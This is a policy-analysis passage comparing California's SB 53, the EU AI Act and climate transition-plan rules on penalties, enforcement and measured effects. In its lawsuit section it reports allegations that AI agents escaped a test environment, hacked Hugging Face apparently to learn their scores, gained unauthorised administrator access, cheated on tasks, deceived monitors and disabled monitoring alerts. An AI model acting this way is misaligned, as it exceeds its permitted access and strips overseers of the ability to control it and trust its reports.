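| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.0025%, then 0.0075% |
| AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of turnover or €15 million | €15 million, slightly over 3% | $1.2 billion, or 3% |

The smaller developer earns $1 million, California's maximum penalty per violation, in about 17 and a half hours, and the larger one earns it in about 13 minutes. To match the EU's limit, the Attorney General would have to prove 1,200 violations by the larger developer, each penalized at the maximum, or 15 to 20 by the smaller one. California's cap is therefore smallest, relative to revenue, for the companies that can afford to train the most powerful models.

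A fine of 3% of annual turnover is only about 11 days' revenue. If a fine were the only consequence, a developer that gained a month of sales by skipping a safety test could pay the largest possible EU fine and still come out ahead. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is probably the greater threat, since it can stop the sales. SB 53's penalty provision gives the Attorney General no similar power.

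Article 101 also contains some protection for honest mistakes. The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently, so a provider that took proper care and still got an estimate wrong should not be fined. The grounds for a fine include breaking the act's duties, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, refusing access for an evaluation, and ignoring a request to reduce a risk. When it sets the amount, the Commission must take account of commitments the provider made under a code of practice, so signing the Code can reduce a fine but gives no immunity.

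As adopted in 2024, the EU's due-diligence directive required member states to set their maximum fine at no less than 5% of a company's worldwide turnover. Omnibus I replaced this minimum with an upper limit of 3%. For a company with €1.5 billion in turnover, the smallest the directive now covers, the maximum fine falls from at least €75 million to €45 million.

Omnibus I also removed the directive's EU-wide rule on when companies must compensate victims, leaving the question to national law. This did not affect transition plans, because the rule covered failures to prevent or end harm, not the Article 22 duty to have a plan. Under the directive, only a supervisory authority could have enforced that duty, much as only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53.

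If California raised its cap to a percentage of revenue, it would also need a better safe harbour. A developer might publish an ambitious target when the maximum fine for missing it is $1 million, but it is much less likely to do so when the maximum is $1.2 billion, unless the law clearly excuses a developer that misses a target despite an honest forecast.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

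On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. This is California's first major lawsuit over the safety of frontier models, and its caption cites neither SB 53 nor a safety framework. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack lasting about two and a half days, in which hundreds of AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment and worked together to break into Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts the number of agents at about 700. OpenAI said its system reached Hugging Face's servers using stolen credentials and a previously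 unknown vulnerability, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated the attack and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to find out how the test would score them. No person directed them to attack anyone. The state argues that OpenAI is responsible anyway, because it knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

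The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of an escape in the preceding weeks and learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. It describes other incidents, including one in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. IBTimes UK reports an allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The state also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though these incidents were not necessarily cyberattacks.

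### The statements the state calls deceptive

In its first claim, the state challenges OpenAI's assurances about its own safety work under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in research environments secure enough to prevent a breakout, and ran experimental sessions under strict control with constant oversight.

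The complaint calls these statements misleading because OpenAI allegedly lacked the monitoring and containment it described. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept experimenting despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. The introduction doesn't identify the policies, which could be the Preparedness Framework, the Frontier Governance Framework or unpublished rules.

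The Associated Press quotes a later passage in which Bonta writes that OpenAI had in fact developed models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive those monitoring them. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

These are mostly statements about the present, so a safe harbour for forecasts wouldn't help OpenAI much. A company's claim that it constantly monitors its tests, for example, is already true or false when the company makes it. OpenAI's own account gives Bonta some support. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), a report by NPR, says the company admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

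Other parts of the complaint are weaker. It criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from models during experiments, but evaluators often need versions without safeguards to find out what a model can do, and the Code expects providers to supply them. The stronger allegation is that OpenAI let these versions run where they could reach the internet. The state also says OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. This helps show that the attack was foreseeable, but makes it harder to argue that OpenAI hid the danger. Bonta would have to show that OpenAI misled people about how well it controlled its own models, even though it was open about the general danger.

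The second claim is public nuisance, a doctrine that lets the state act against conduct that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. This claim doesn't require the state to prove that OpenAI deceived anyone. The state argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

### What the state wants and how OpenAI answers

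California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, including monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also asks for the return of money or property acquired through unfair competition, for OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and for penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant.

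That sum looks small next to SB 53's $1 million. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count far more violations under this law. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial court had counted individual communications with doctors and patients as violations. If a court counted OpenAI's safety assurances in a similar way, the company could owe far more under the old statute than under SB 53.

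OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the large laboratories have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions. He said most of the cases OpenAI had found were of low severity, with limited or no impact, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which summarises reports by the *Guardian* and the BBC.

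The point about other laboratories is accurate, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed that their models broke into systems without permission, but it doesn't rebut the claim that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards. It may even help the state prove foreseeability, because a company that knows the whole industry has a problem can't easily call an incident a surprise. The point is more relevant to the remedy. If every laboratory has the same weakness, a general rule would work better than an order against one of them, which would leave the others free to continue.

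OpenAI and the state also disagree about how much the company has disclosed. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the Attorney General's office. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. According to KPBS, the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. SB 53's whistleblower rules are meant to counter that kind of pressure.

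### Why the state may have avoided SB 53

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face. The complaint alleges misleading safety statements and broken company policies, which both sound like violations of the act. But its caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public-nuisance provision of the Civil Code, and its introduction doesn't mention SB 53. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the act is a poor fit for an incident like this one.

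One possible reason is that the act focuses on catastrophe. Its false-statement rules cover catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. To use the rule on catastrophic risk, Bonta would have to link OpenAI's assurances about test environments to harm on the scale the act defines. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can argue that the statements were likely to deceive the public without showing that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive, and SB 53's good-faith exception doesn't apply.

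The act's definition of a critical safety incident may also be too narrow. It includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, but the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack might qualify under that part, but OpenAI's lawyers would have many grounds to dispute it. The same gap could explain why the Attorney General had to subpoena information about the 80 losses of control. If SB 53 required the developer to report them all, the state should already have had a report on each.

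Proving a breach of the framework would be difficult too. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on a single condition in a table, and it is uncertain which of OpenAI's documents now counts as its legal framework. A nuisance claim avoids both problems. It also suits Bonta's request for an order that changes OpenAI's testing, whereas SB 53 provides for penalties.

The absence of an SB 53 claim may have routine explanations. Lawyers tend to prefer a statute that courts have interpreted for decades to one that no court has applied. Bonta could add an SB 53 claim later, once he has more documents. And because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, the state can rely on a breach of another statute within its first claim without citing that statute in the caption. The absence of a separate claim therefore doesn't show that SB 53 has failed or that OpenAI complied with it.

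The lesson for drafters of similar laws is to let the enforcer seek a court order as well as a fine, and to require reports of serious losses of control even when nobody is hurt. The Attorneys General of Illinois and New York may face the same choice between a specialised act and a general one.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so private parties have also had to rely on other laws. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit, according to Bot Mutiny. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over risks to consumers' digital security.

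### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began, which gave them time to adjust. For models already on the market when the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine, a formal evaluation or an order to restrict a model under these powers. The powers are only four months old, and the Commission would normally begin with a request for information, which it need not publish. Before it can fine a provider, it must send its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

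An attack like the one on Hugging Face would be easier to handle under the EU's procedure in one respect, because the Commission would not have to prove that anyone was deceived or that the public suffered a nuisance. It could ask for test records, evaluate the model and request better safeguards. It could also fine a provider just for giving incomplete or misleading answers, whereas Bonta has had to make OpenAI's replies to his subpoenas part of a much larger lawsuit.

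## What published plans have changed in practice

A rule on company plans can lead more companies to publish one, improve what the plans contain, or change how companies behave. It can do one of these without the others. For example, 100 more companies might publish plans copied from the same template, with no change in quality or conduct. Researchers have counted climate plans fairly well and graded them by several inconsistent methods, but they have hardly tested whether the plans change what companies do. There is even less evidence on AI, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

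### More companies say they have a climate plan

The most useful count comes from EFRAG's *State of Play 2026* (2026). EFRAG, which drafts the EU's sustainability reporting standards, collected 905 English-language statements for the 2025 financial year, all with third-party assurance, and used a language model to answer 18 questions about each one. It found that 69% of companies declared a climate transition plan, compared with 55% of the 656 companies in the previous year's sample.

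EFRAG found the same 14-point rise among the 554 companies in both samples. This suggests that the rise wasn't just due to the newer sample's different mix of companies, which includes a larger proportion of Swedish and Norwegian ones.

Errors by the language model are a smaller worry. EFRAG's staff checked about 45 statements (5%) by hand and accepted the model's answers to a question if they found fewer than three major errors and fewer than five minor ones. A model that made a major error on 10% of statements would have about a 16% chance of meeting the limit on major errors, so the 69% could be several points off. The rise is more reliable than the 69% itself, provided the model made similar mistakes in both years.

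ESRS E1 may explain some of the increase. It requires companies without a plan to say when they will adopt one, and some may have kept to the date they gave in their first report. Others may have been preparing for the plan duty in the due-diligence directive, which the EU had not yet repealed while companies were working on their 2025 plans. Still others may have started to call an existing climate strategy a transition plan. The companies in both samples cut their sustainability statements from 108 pages to 103 on average, which is a hint that many of them did not add a substantial new document.

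EFRAG's figures can't separate these explanations because they include no comparison group and no data from before the rules. EFRAG's *State of Play 2025* (2025) covered the first reports that companies had to write under the standards, so the 55% already includes any effect the rules had in their first year. A better study could compare companies in member states that were late in writing the reporting directive into national law with similar companies elsewhere. It would have to include companies that ignored the EU standards, which EFRAG left out.

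Other surveys give much lower shares. CDP's *Planos de Transição Climática*, a summary of answers to the non-profit's 2025 questionnaire, puts the share of organisations with a plan at 32%. The accounting firm EY picked 611 companies in 41 countries for the quality of their climate information and examined their reports. OKDiario's *Sólo una de cada cinco grandes empresas españolas tiene un plan* reports that 41% of these companies said they had a plan and only 20% had one they could carry out, though its headline wrongly presents the companies as Spanish.

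| Source | Companies | How it counted | Share with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFRAG, reports for 2025 | 905 with assured statements under the EU standards | Language model reading each statement, with manual checks | 69% |
| EY, 2026 survey | 611 in 41 countries, chosen for good climate disclosure | Review of company reports | 41% (20% with a plan EY considers workable) |
| CDP, 2025 answers | Organisations that fill in its questionnaire | Companies' own answers | 32% |

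The gap between 69% and 32% doesn't measure the effect of EU law. Companies that report under the EU standards are mostly large and listed, and their investors were already pressing them for plans. CDP's respondents include many smaller companies that answer because a big customer asked them to. EY chose good disclosers, which should have raised its figure, but the figure is still far below EFRAG's, so EY and EFRAG probably also define a plan differently.

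Comparing editions of the same survey can be just as misleading. EY (2025) studied 857 companies in its previous edition, all of which either had a transition plan or planned to disclose one. The share with a plan would therefore be higher in that group than among the 611, and the difference would not mean that companies had given up planning.

CDP's data also allow a rough test of voluntary promises. Of the companies that committed in 2023 to develop a plan within two years and kept reporting to CDP, 41% had delivered one and 52% said they were on track to do so by the end of 2025. These figures leave out companies that stopped reporting, and a company that abandons its promise may well stop answering the questionnaire. If 1,000 companies had made the promise and 300 had stopped reporting, for example, 41% of the remaining 700 would be 287, or 29% of those that promised.

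### Targets are common and budgets are rare

*Using AI to assess corporate climate transition disclosures* (Colesanti Senni, Schimanski and colleagues, 2025) graded the disclosures of 143 of the world's biggest corporate emitters, all on the list of Climate Action 100+, an investor campaign. The researchers condensed 28 transition plan frameworks into 64 yes-or-no questions, with comments from an advisory board. They then used a language model to look for the answers in each company's sustainability report for 2022. The average company disclosed 23 of the 64 items, and the best disclosed 43.

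A "yes" meant that the report contained the information, not that the plan was good. Twenty-eight people from 26 institutions, including regulators and investors, checked the tool, and 81% found that it summarised the relevant content correctly without making things up. However, 11 said they would only partly trust its answers.

The researchers classed each question as "talk" if it concerned targets or general management, and as "walk" if it concerned specific action that somebody could already verify. They concluded that companies disclose more talk than walk. Their lists of the most and least disclosed items support this only modestly. Four of the seven most disclosed items are talk, and the three walk items include the company's emissions from its own sites and its renewable energy strategy. Four of the six least disclosed items are walk.

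The wording of the questions explains some of the difference. One of the rarest items is an explicit statement that the company has stopped, or will immediately stop, supporting new fossil fuel exploration. Few oil companies could truthfully say that, and most airlines would have no reason to. Another item requires comprehensive evidence that a company "fully and completely" integrates its climate strategy into everything from product development to closing old assets, which even a company with an excellent plan could fail to provide.

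Weak financial detail is a sturdier finding, because four organisations using different methods all report it:

- TPI Centre's *Publicly-listed companies lack credible climate transition plans* (2025) covers 2,000 of the largest listed companies. Only 2% had aligned their capital spending with their long-term emissions goals, and under 1% had a plan to phase out spending on carbon-intensive assets. The centre is part of the London School of Economics.
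- World Benchmarking Alliance's *Transition planning as core economic strategy* (2025) puts the share of companies that disclose figures for low-carbon investment at 25%.
- EY found that 60% of its 611 companies don't explain how they will finance their climate plans.
- CDP found credible disclosure of financial planning in 17% of cases in 2025, up from 5% in 2023.

These percentages differ because they come from different tests. A company can publish what it spent on wind farms without showing that the spending is enough to meet its target, and the TPI Centre looked for something closer to evidence that it is enough. The rise in CDP's figure is the best sign that plans are improving in this respect. But CDP says its method is still evolving, and it has no comparison group of companies without reporting rules.

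The TPI Centre's overall grades show the same pattern. The average company is at level 3 on a scale that runs up to level 5, meaning it considers climate in its day-to-day operations but falls short on strategic planning. A later update, TPI Centre's *Publication of updated TPI MQ data and upcoming fivefold expansion in 2026* (2025), reports that 55% of companies are at level 3. No company meets every criterion for level 5, according to the chair of TPI, the investor initiative that the centre works for.

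### How much the score depends on the grader

CDP states that fewer than 1% of the plans companies disclose are credible, but this mostly reflects an all-or-nothing test that requires companies to disclose against all 23 of its key indicators. If a typical company had an 80% chance of satisfying each indicator, independently of the others, only about 0.6% of companies would satisfy all 23. In reality, companies that do well on one indicator tend to do well on others, so the average pass rate that would produce CDP's result is lower than 80%, but a result under 1% is still a poor measure of the average plan. CDP's breakdown is more informative. In 2025, 47% of its respondents disclosed against at least eight indicators, and 15% against at least 16.

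The number of companies that meet all of CDP's criteria also changes when CDP changes the criteria. In an earlier round, Reuters reported that 81 of 18,600 companies had disclosed against all 21 indicators that CDP then used, down from 135 the year before. CDP attributed the drop to "raising the bar", not to worse plans. In a later round, Sustainable Investor reported 140. Changes in these figures therefore partly reflect changes in CDP's standards, not in the quality of plans.

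EFRAG changed one of its measures in a similar way. Its first edition reported that 70% of companies with a transition plan had near-term targets compatible with 1.5 °C, counting only emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. The new figure is 57%, but it covers every company that considers climate change material, requires both near-term and long-term targets to be compatible, and includes emissions in the value chain. The two figures therefore don't show whether ambition rose, fell or stayed the same.

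Both numbers also come from the companies' own claims. The TPI Centre measured 554 companies in 12 high-emitting sectors against sector benchmarks and found that together they were on course to exceed even their budget for 2 °C by 13%. The samples are different, so this doesn't prove that companies in EFRAG's 57% are exaggerating. But a regulator who judged the ambition of plans by counting companies' claims would reach a much more favorable conclusion than one who measured their targets.

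Companies look best when measured by self-reported compliance. The FCA found that 92% of FTSE 350 companies complied with the TCFD's climate recommendations in their 2025 annual reports, according to the Cyprus Mail. A company can follow the recommendations without having a transition plan, so the figure doesn't measure how many companies have one.

The share of companies reporting consistent disclosures also leaves little room to show improvement. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA and FRC review TCFD disclosures by premium listed companies* summarises the UK regulators' review of the first reports under the rule, for 2021. Over 90% of the premium-listed companies they examined were already reporting consistent disclosures, though the regulators still wanted further improvements. The earlier and later groups of companies are not the same, but a measure that starts above 90% can't show whether reports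 got much better over the next four years. The FCA's *Review of TCFD-aligned disclosures by premium listed commercial companies* states that the rule was meant to improve both the quantity and the quality of disclosures, but the regulator has good evidence only on quantity.

### Plans and emissions

Colesanti Senni and colleagues found that companies which disclosed more tended to emit less, both in total and relative to their size, except for total emissions from purchased energy. They did not claim that disclosure caused the difference. Low emissions could easily lead to more disclosure, since companies with low emissions have more to boast about. They also found wide differences between sectors.

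Technology is another reason to be cautious about crediting plans with emissions cuts. Between 2020 and 2023, carmakers and electricity companies cut their emissions intensity at nearly five times the rate of cement and steel companies, according to the TPI Centre. Its researchers point out that electric cars and renewable power are commercially mature, while cleaner ways of making cement are not. A power company that replaced a coal plant with wind turbines because they were cheaper would have cut its emissions even without a plan, and it would probably have published a good plan too.

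Many companies act without a formal plan. CDP (2025) found emissions-reduction initiatives at 72% of nearly 12,000 companies, over twice the share of its respondents that reported having a transition plan. EY found much the same in its 2026 survey, and BusinessGreen's *'Decarbonisation activity is widespread'* (2026) reports that only a small group of leaders have plans in place. At many companies, a law that required plans would therefore add a document to work already under way. The important question is whether the document would speed up that work, which surveys of this kind cannot answer.

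### What causal studies of emissions reporting found

The best causal evidence concerns a simpler duty, reporting last year's emissions. Since 2013 the UK has required listed companies incorporated there to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies' emissions with those of other European companies that had no such duty. It used plant-level data from the EU's carbon market, which measured both groups in the same way before and after the duty took effect.

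This method is called difference-in-differences. For example, if British companies cut their emissions by 10% while the others cut theirs by 2%, the estimated effect of the rule is 8 percentage points. The researchers estimated a cut of about 8% relative to the comparison group and found no significant change in the companies' gross margins.

The method works only if the two groups' emissions would otherwise have followed the same trend. In April 2013, however, the UK introduced a minimum carbon price for power generation, which would have cut British electricity producers' emissions relative to their European rivals anyway. An estimate is therefore convincing only if it doesn't depend on those producers. The EU's carbon market also covers only plants in participating countries, so a company that moved production to Asia would appear to have cut its emissions.

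Since 2010, the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required US facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the data. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, compared power plants that had to report with plants that did not. The reporting plants cut their emissions per unit of electricity by 7%, and the effect was stronger at plants owned by publicly traded companies.

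They also found evidence that companies dodged disclosure by shifting emissions from their reporting plants to plants they owned that didn't report. This inflates the estimated effect because it makes the reporting plants look cleaner and the comparison plants look dirtier. For example, if a company shifts 5,000 tonnes from a reporting plant that emits 100,000 tonnes to a non-reporting plant that emits 20,000, the first plant's emissions fall by 5% and the second's rise by 25%, but the total is unchanged.

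Cheap shale gas is another possible explanation. It displaced coal over the same years, and large coal plants, which had to report, had more to gain from switching than small plants. New federal limits on mercury and other toxic pollution also pushed some big coal plants to close.

*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) estimates that emissions from industrial facilities in the same programme fell by 7.9% after the data became public. Tomar thinks this happened because managers could compare their facilities with competitors' for the first time. They seem to have done so partly because they expected Congress or the agency to regulate emissions and wanted to know how much this would harm them.

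*Different rays of sunlight* (Matisoff 2013), however, found that two earlier schemes had no effect on the emissions of companies' plants. It compared companies in each scheme with similar companies outside it. The schemes were the mandatory carbon reporting programmes of several US states and CDP's voluntary questionnaire, which asked companies about their carbon management as well as their emissions. CDP's questionnaire was the closest of all these schemes to a transition plan disclosure. It was new and voluntary, so the result supports only limited conclusions, but it is a reason not to assume that every kind of climate disclosure cuts emissions by 8%.

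None of these studies tested transition plans. The most plausible mechanism in them, comparison with competitors, depends on a figure in tonnes that means the same thing at every plant. Transition plans contain some figures like that, but they consist mostly of promises, assumptions and descriptions that managers can't rank. Safety frameworks are even harder to compare because AI risk has no common unit. Tomar's other mechanism, fear of stricter laws, could carry over to AI more easily. A developer that expects mandatory safety rules has a reason to find out early how much it would have to change.

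### Grades for AI safety frameworks

Researchers have also given AI safety frameworks low grades. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and respond to risks, and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

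Nearly all the companies had failed to quantify how much risk they would tolerate, specify capability thresholds at which they would pause development, or look systematically for unidentified risks. Climate plans typically set a target without a budget, but safety frameworks typically lack both.

A company that copied the best existing practice among its competitors on each of the paper's criteria would score 52%. A developer could thus raise its score a great deal without inventing anything. But a law that required every developer to match the best of its peers on each criterion would still leave the frameworks with only about half the available points, at least on these criteria.

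SaferAI, the nonprofit where the researchers work, had rated five companies in a separate exercise in July 2025. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. These ratings are based on what a company has written, so a developer can improve its score by editing a document. The ratings also go out of date quickly. When Anthropic got the highest rating, its policy still contained a promise to pause development, which the company dropped in February 2026.

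The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, had a panel of experts grade eight companies on 35 indicators for the winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D-minus. The index covers six areas, including safety frameworks, current harms, and how much companies share with the public. A company could therefore improve its grade without changing its framework.

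Both gradings put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, which is mild evidence that the gradings measure something real. They differ on Meta, which ranked above Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings and well below it in the index. Small differences in score mean very little, because there are so few companies and the graders choose their own criteria.

All of these gradings came out before SB 53 took effect. Nobody appears to have published a study scoring the same companies' frameworks before and after the act, or before and after they signed the Code. There are only a few individual cases, and they point in different directions. OpenAI's extra document for regulators added a topic, while Anthropic's seems to commit the company to much less than its voluntary policy does.

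### What a fair test of the AI laws would need

Most of the developers SB 53 covers already had a safety framework, so counting frameworks would be a nearly useless test of the law. An evaluation has to look at what the frameworks contain and how developers behave.

Having so few companies makes the law's effect hard to measure, but a large and uniform effect would be visible even with ten. Suppose graders scored five covered developers and five others, before and after the law. If the law had no effect and the two groups were otherwise alike, the five covered developers would have a 1 in 252 chance of showing the five largest improvements. A moderate effect, or one that changed only two of the five developers, would be indistinguishable from chance variation.

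But developers with more than $500 million in revenue also have bigger safety teams, more lawyers and more journalists watching them than developers below that threshold. Most of the covered developers have also signed the Code, which came out only a few months before SB 53, so a simple comparison of the groups could not separate the Code's effect from the law's. And the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 gave every developer a reason to rewrite its safety documents, whatever the law required.

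Comparing topics within each framework would partly solve this problem. SB 53's list includes the security of model weights and the risks of internal use, but not forecasts of dangerous abilities, which only the Code requires. If a framework improved after January 2026 on the topics that SB 53 lists and not on others, the law would be a more likely cause than greater general caution or a better safety team, either of which should improve the whole document. The comparison would work best on versions from before July 2026, because the attack drew attention to the kind of internal risk that SB 53 covers.

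The best baseline would be the versions of developers' frameworks in force before the Code came out in July 2025, if somebody kept copies. Developers knew by September 2025 what SB 53 would require, and some wrote their compliance documents before it took effect, so a baseline from December 2025 would already include part of the law's effect. Graders should apply one set of criteria, fixed in advance, to every version, and if possible should not know which version they are reading. Changing the criteria partway makes a trend hard to interpret, as happened with CDP's indicators.

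Conduct is harder to observe. Outsiders can check whether a developer published its report on time and how long it says outside testers had with the model, but not whether it ran every test it promised. The confidential documents that developers send to California and the AI Office contain more information. Either authority could publish totals, but there are so few companies that readers might guess which ones the totals describe. No comparable audits exist from before the Illinois law, so the audits it requires can show whether compliance improves from year to year, but not whether the law made developers safer.

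Even a complete and accurate record of departures could mislead, because the developer decides how much to promise. A developer might make 40 promises specific enough to check and keep 36 of them. Its lawyers might then rewrite the framework to contain only five such promises, all of which it keeps. An evaluation that reported only the compliance rate would show an improvement from 90% to 100%, although the number of checkable promises kept had fallen from 36 to five.

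## Why climate mandates were cut back, and whether AI laws face the same pressure

The EU repealed its transition plan duty before any company had to comply, so researchers will never learn how it would have affected emissions. Opponents of the duty complained about cost, competitiveness, legal risk and duplicated rules. Opponents of AI laws now make the same complaints, though some don't apply well to AI laws.

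### How the EU removed the plan duty

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive became law on 24 May 2024 after two years of negotiation. Two weeks later, elections moved the European Parliament to the right. On 26 February 2025 the European Commission proposed Omnibus I, with the stated aim of cutting red tape and making European companies more competitive.

The Commission proposed keeping the duty to adopt a transition plan but dropping the requirement that companies put it into effect. The Council, where national governments vote, took a similar position in June and added a two-year delay.

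The full deletion of the plan duty came from the Parliament. In October its members voted 318 to 309 to reject a compromise that the legal affairs committee had approved. The European People's Party, the centre-right group with the most seats, then formed a majority with parties to its right. On 13 November this majority voted 382 to 249 for a position without any plan duty. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* describes this majority as a new coalition of conservative and right-wing parties.

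The Council accepted the deletion in a provisional agreement on 9 December. The Parliament approved the final text a week later by 428 votes to 218, and the Council adopted it on 24 February 2026. The EU published it on 26 February, exactly a year after the Commission's proposal. The Commission had reopened the directive to soften the plan duty, and a different majority then removed the duty altogether. Legislators who reopen SB 53 to strengthen it run a similar risk that others will weaken it instead, though California's present legislature shows little sign of wanting a weaker act.

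The United States also pressed for the change. Frank Bold, a public-interest law organisation that supported the directive, blames the US administration and American oil and gas companies in its statement *Final Omnibus 1 Agreement*. The directive would have covered large American companies through their sales in the EU. The claim has some support, because the EU promised in an August 2025 joint trade statement with the US to propose changes to the directive's climate transition obligations. The EU's AI Act is exposed to the same kind of pressure, since most providers subject to its strictest rules for general-purpose models are American.

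European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found on 25 November 2025 that the Commission had committed maladministration in preparing the proposal. According to ClientEarth's *CSDDD after the Omnibus I* (2026), the Commission had carried out no impact assessment, had met mainly with selected industry lobbies behind closed doors, and could not show that it had checked the proposal against the EU's climate goals. ClientEarth also cites an analysis that found a 70% match between the proposal and the demands of a few very large trade associations. A Commission that wanted less regulation would have agreed with the lobbies on many points anyway, so the match doesn't prove that they wrote the proposal. But a proper consultation would have shown whether other companies wanted the same changes.

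The Ombudswoman can't block a law, and the Parliament approved Omnibus I three weeks after her finding. The lawyers and academics ClientEarth consulted think the EU's Court of Justice could still strike down the package, which would restore the transition plan duty. This looks unlikely, because the court has held that legislators can skip an impact assessment if they have enough other information. The time limit for a direct challenge also ran out in May 2026, so any new case would have to start in a national court.

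### Retreats in London and Washington

In January 2026 the FCA proposed to make climate reporting under UK SRS S2 compulsory for listed companies. In September it decided instead to apply all of the UK standards on a comply-or-explain basis. According to Mondaq, respondents had warned that a mandate would burden smaller companies disproportionately and could make London a less attractive place to list.

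The FCA declined to tighten a rule, which is a smaller retreat than repealing one. Its 2020 climate rules already let companies comply or explain, as the Cyprus Mail notes. The new rules are broader than the January proposal in one respect, because they require foreign companies with a secondary listing in London to comply or explain. The proposal would have let those companies point to their home country's reporting rules instead.

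The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, retreated further. In March 2024 it adopted climate disclosure rules that would have required companies to describe any transition plan adopted to manage a material risk. The SEC suspended the rules a month later while courts considered challenges to them, and in March 2025 it voted to stop defending them. Mondaq reports that it is now rescinding them.

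The UK government may cut disclosure requirements further. Its consultation on simplifying company reports closed on 30 November 2026, and one proposal would remove some explicit environmental, social and governance disclosures from the Companies Act. Listed companies would still have to follow the FCA's rules, but those rules don't cover large private companies, which could lose most of their duty to report on climate if the government removed the act's climate disclosures.

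### Cost

Cost is a strong objection to a rule that covers companies of very different sizes, because a report costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If a climate report costs £150,000 a year, that is 1% of revenue for a listed company with £15 million in sales and 0.001% for one with £15 billion. The FCA could have exempted small companies and kept the mandate for large ones, but it rejected a size threshold as too complex and relaxed the rule for both.

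The EU raised its thresholds sharply. Frank Bold estimates that about 1,600 companies remain under the due-diligence directive, and Clifford Chance expects the directive's scope to shrink by up to 70%. Frank Bold also estimates that the EU's package of changes frees 90% of companies from mandatory sustainability reporting.

SB 53 covers far fewer companies than even the reduced directive, and none of them is small. If a framework and its accompanying reports cost $3 million a year, a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold would spend 0.6% of its revenue on them, and a developer with $40 billion in revenue would spend less than 0.01%. Most of these developers had already written a framework, so the extra cost of publishing one under the act was even lower.

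Carrying out a plan costs much more than publishing it. A steelmaker under Article 22 might have had to replace furnaces, and an AI developer might have to delay a profitable release until a safeguard works. This difference in cost probably explains why the EU removed the conduct duty but kept a reporting duty on plans. It also suggests that SB 53's requirement to "implement" and "comply with" the framework would attract the most opposition. For now a developer can limit that cost by promising less in its framework, whereas Article 22 left companies less room to do so because it set a 1.5 °C benchmark. If California added minimum contents or an adequacy standard, developers would have a stronger reason to oppose the act.

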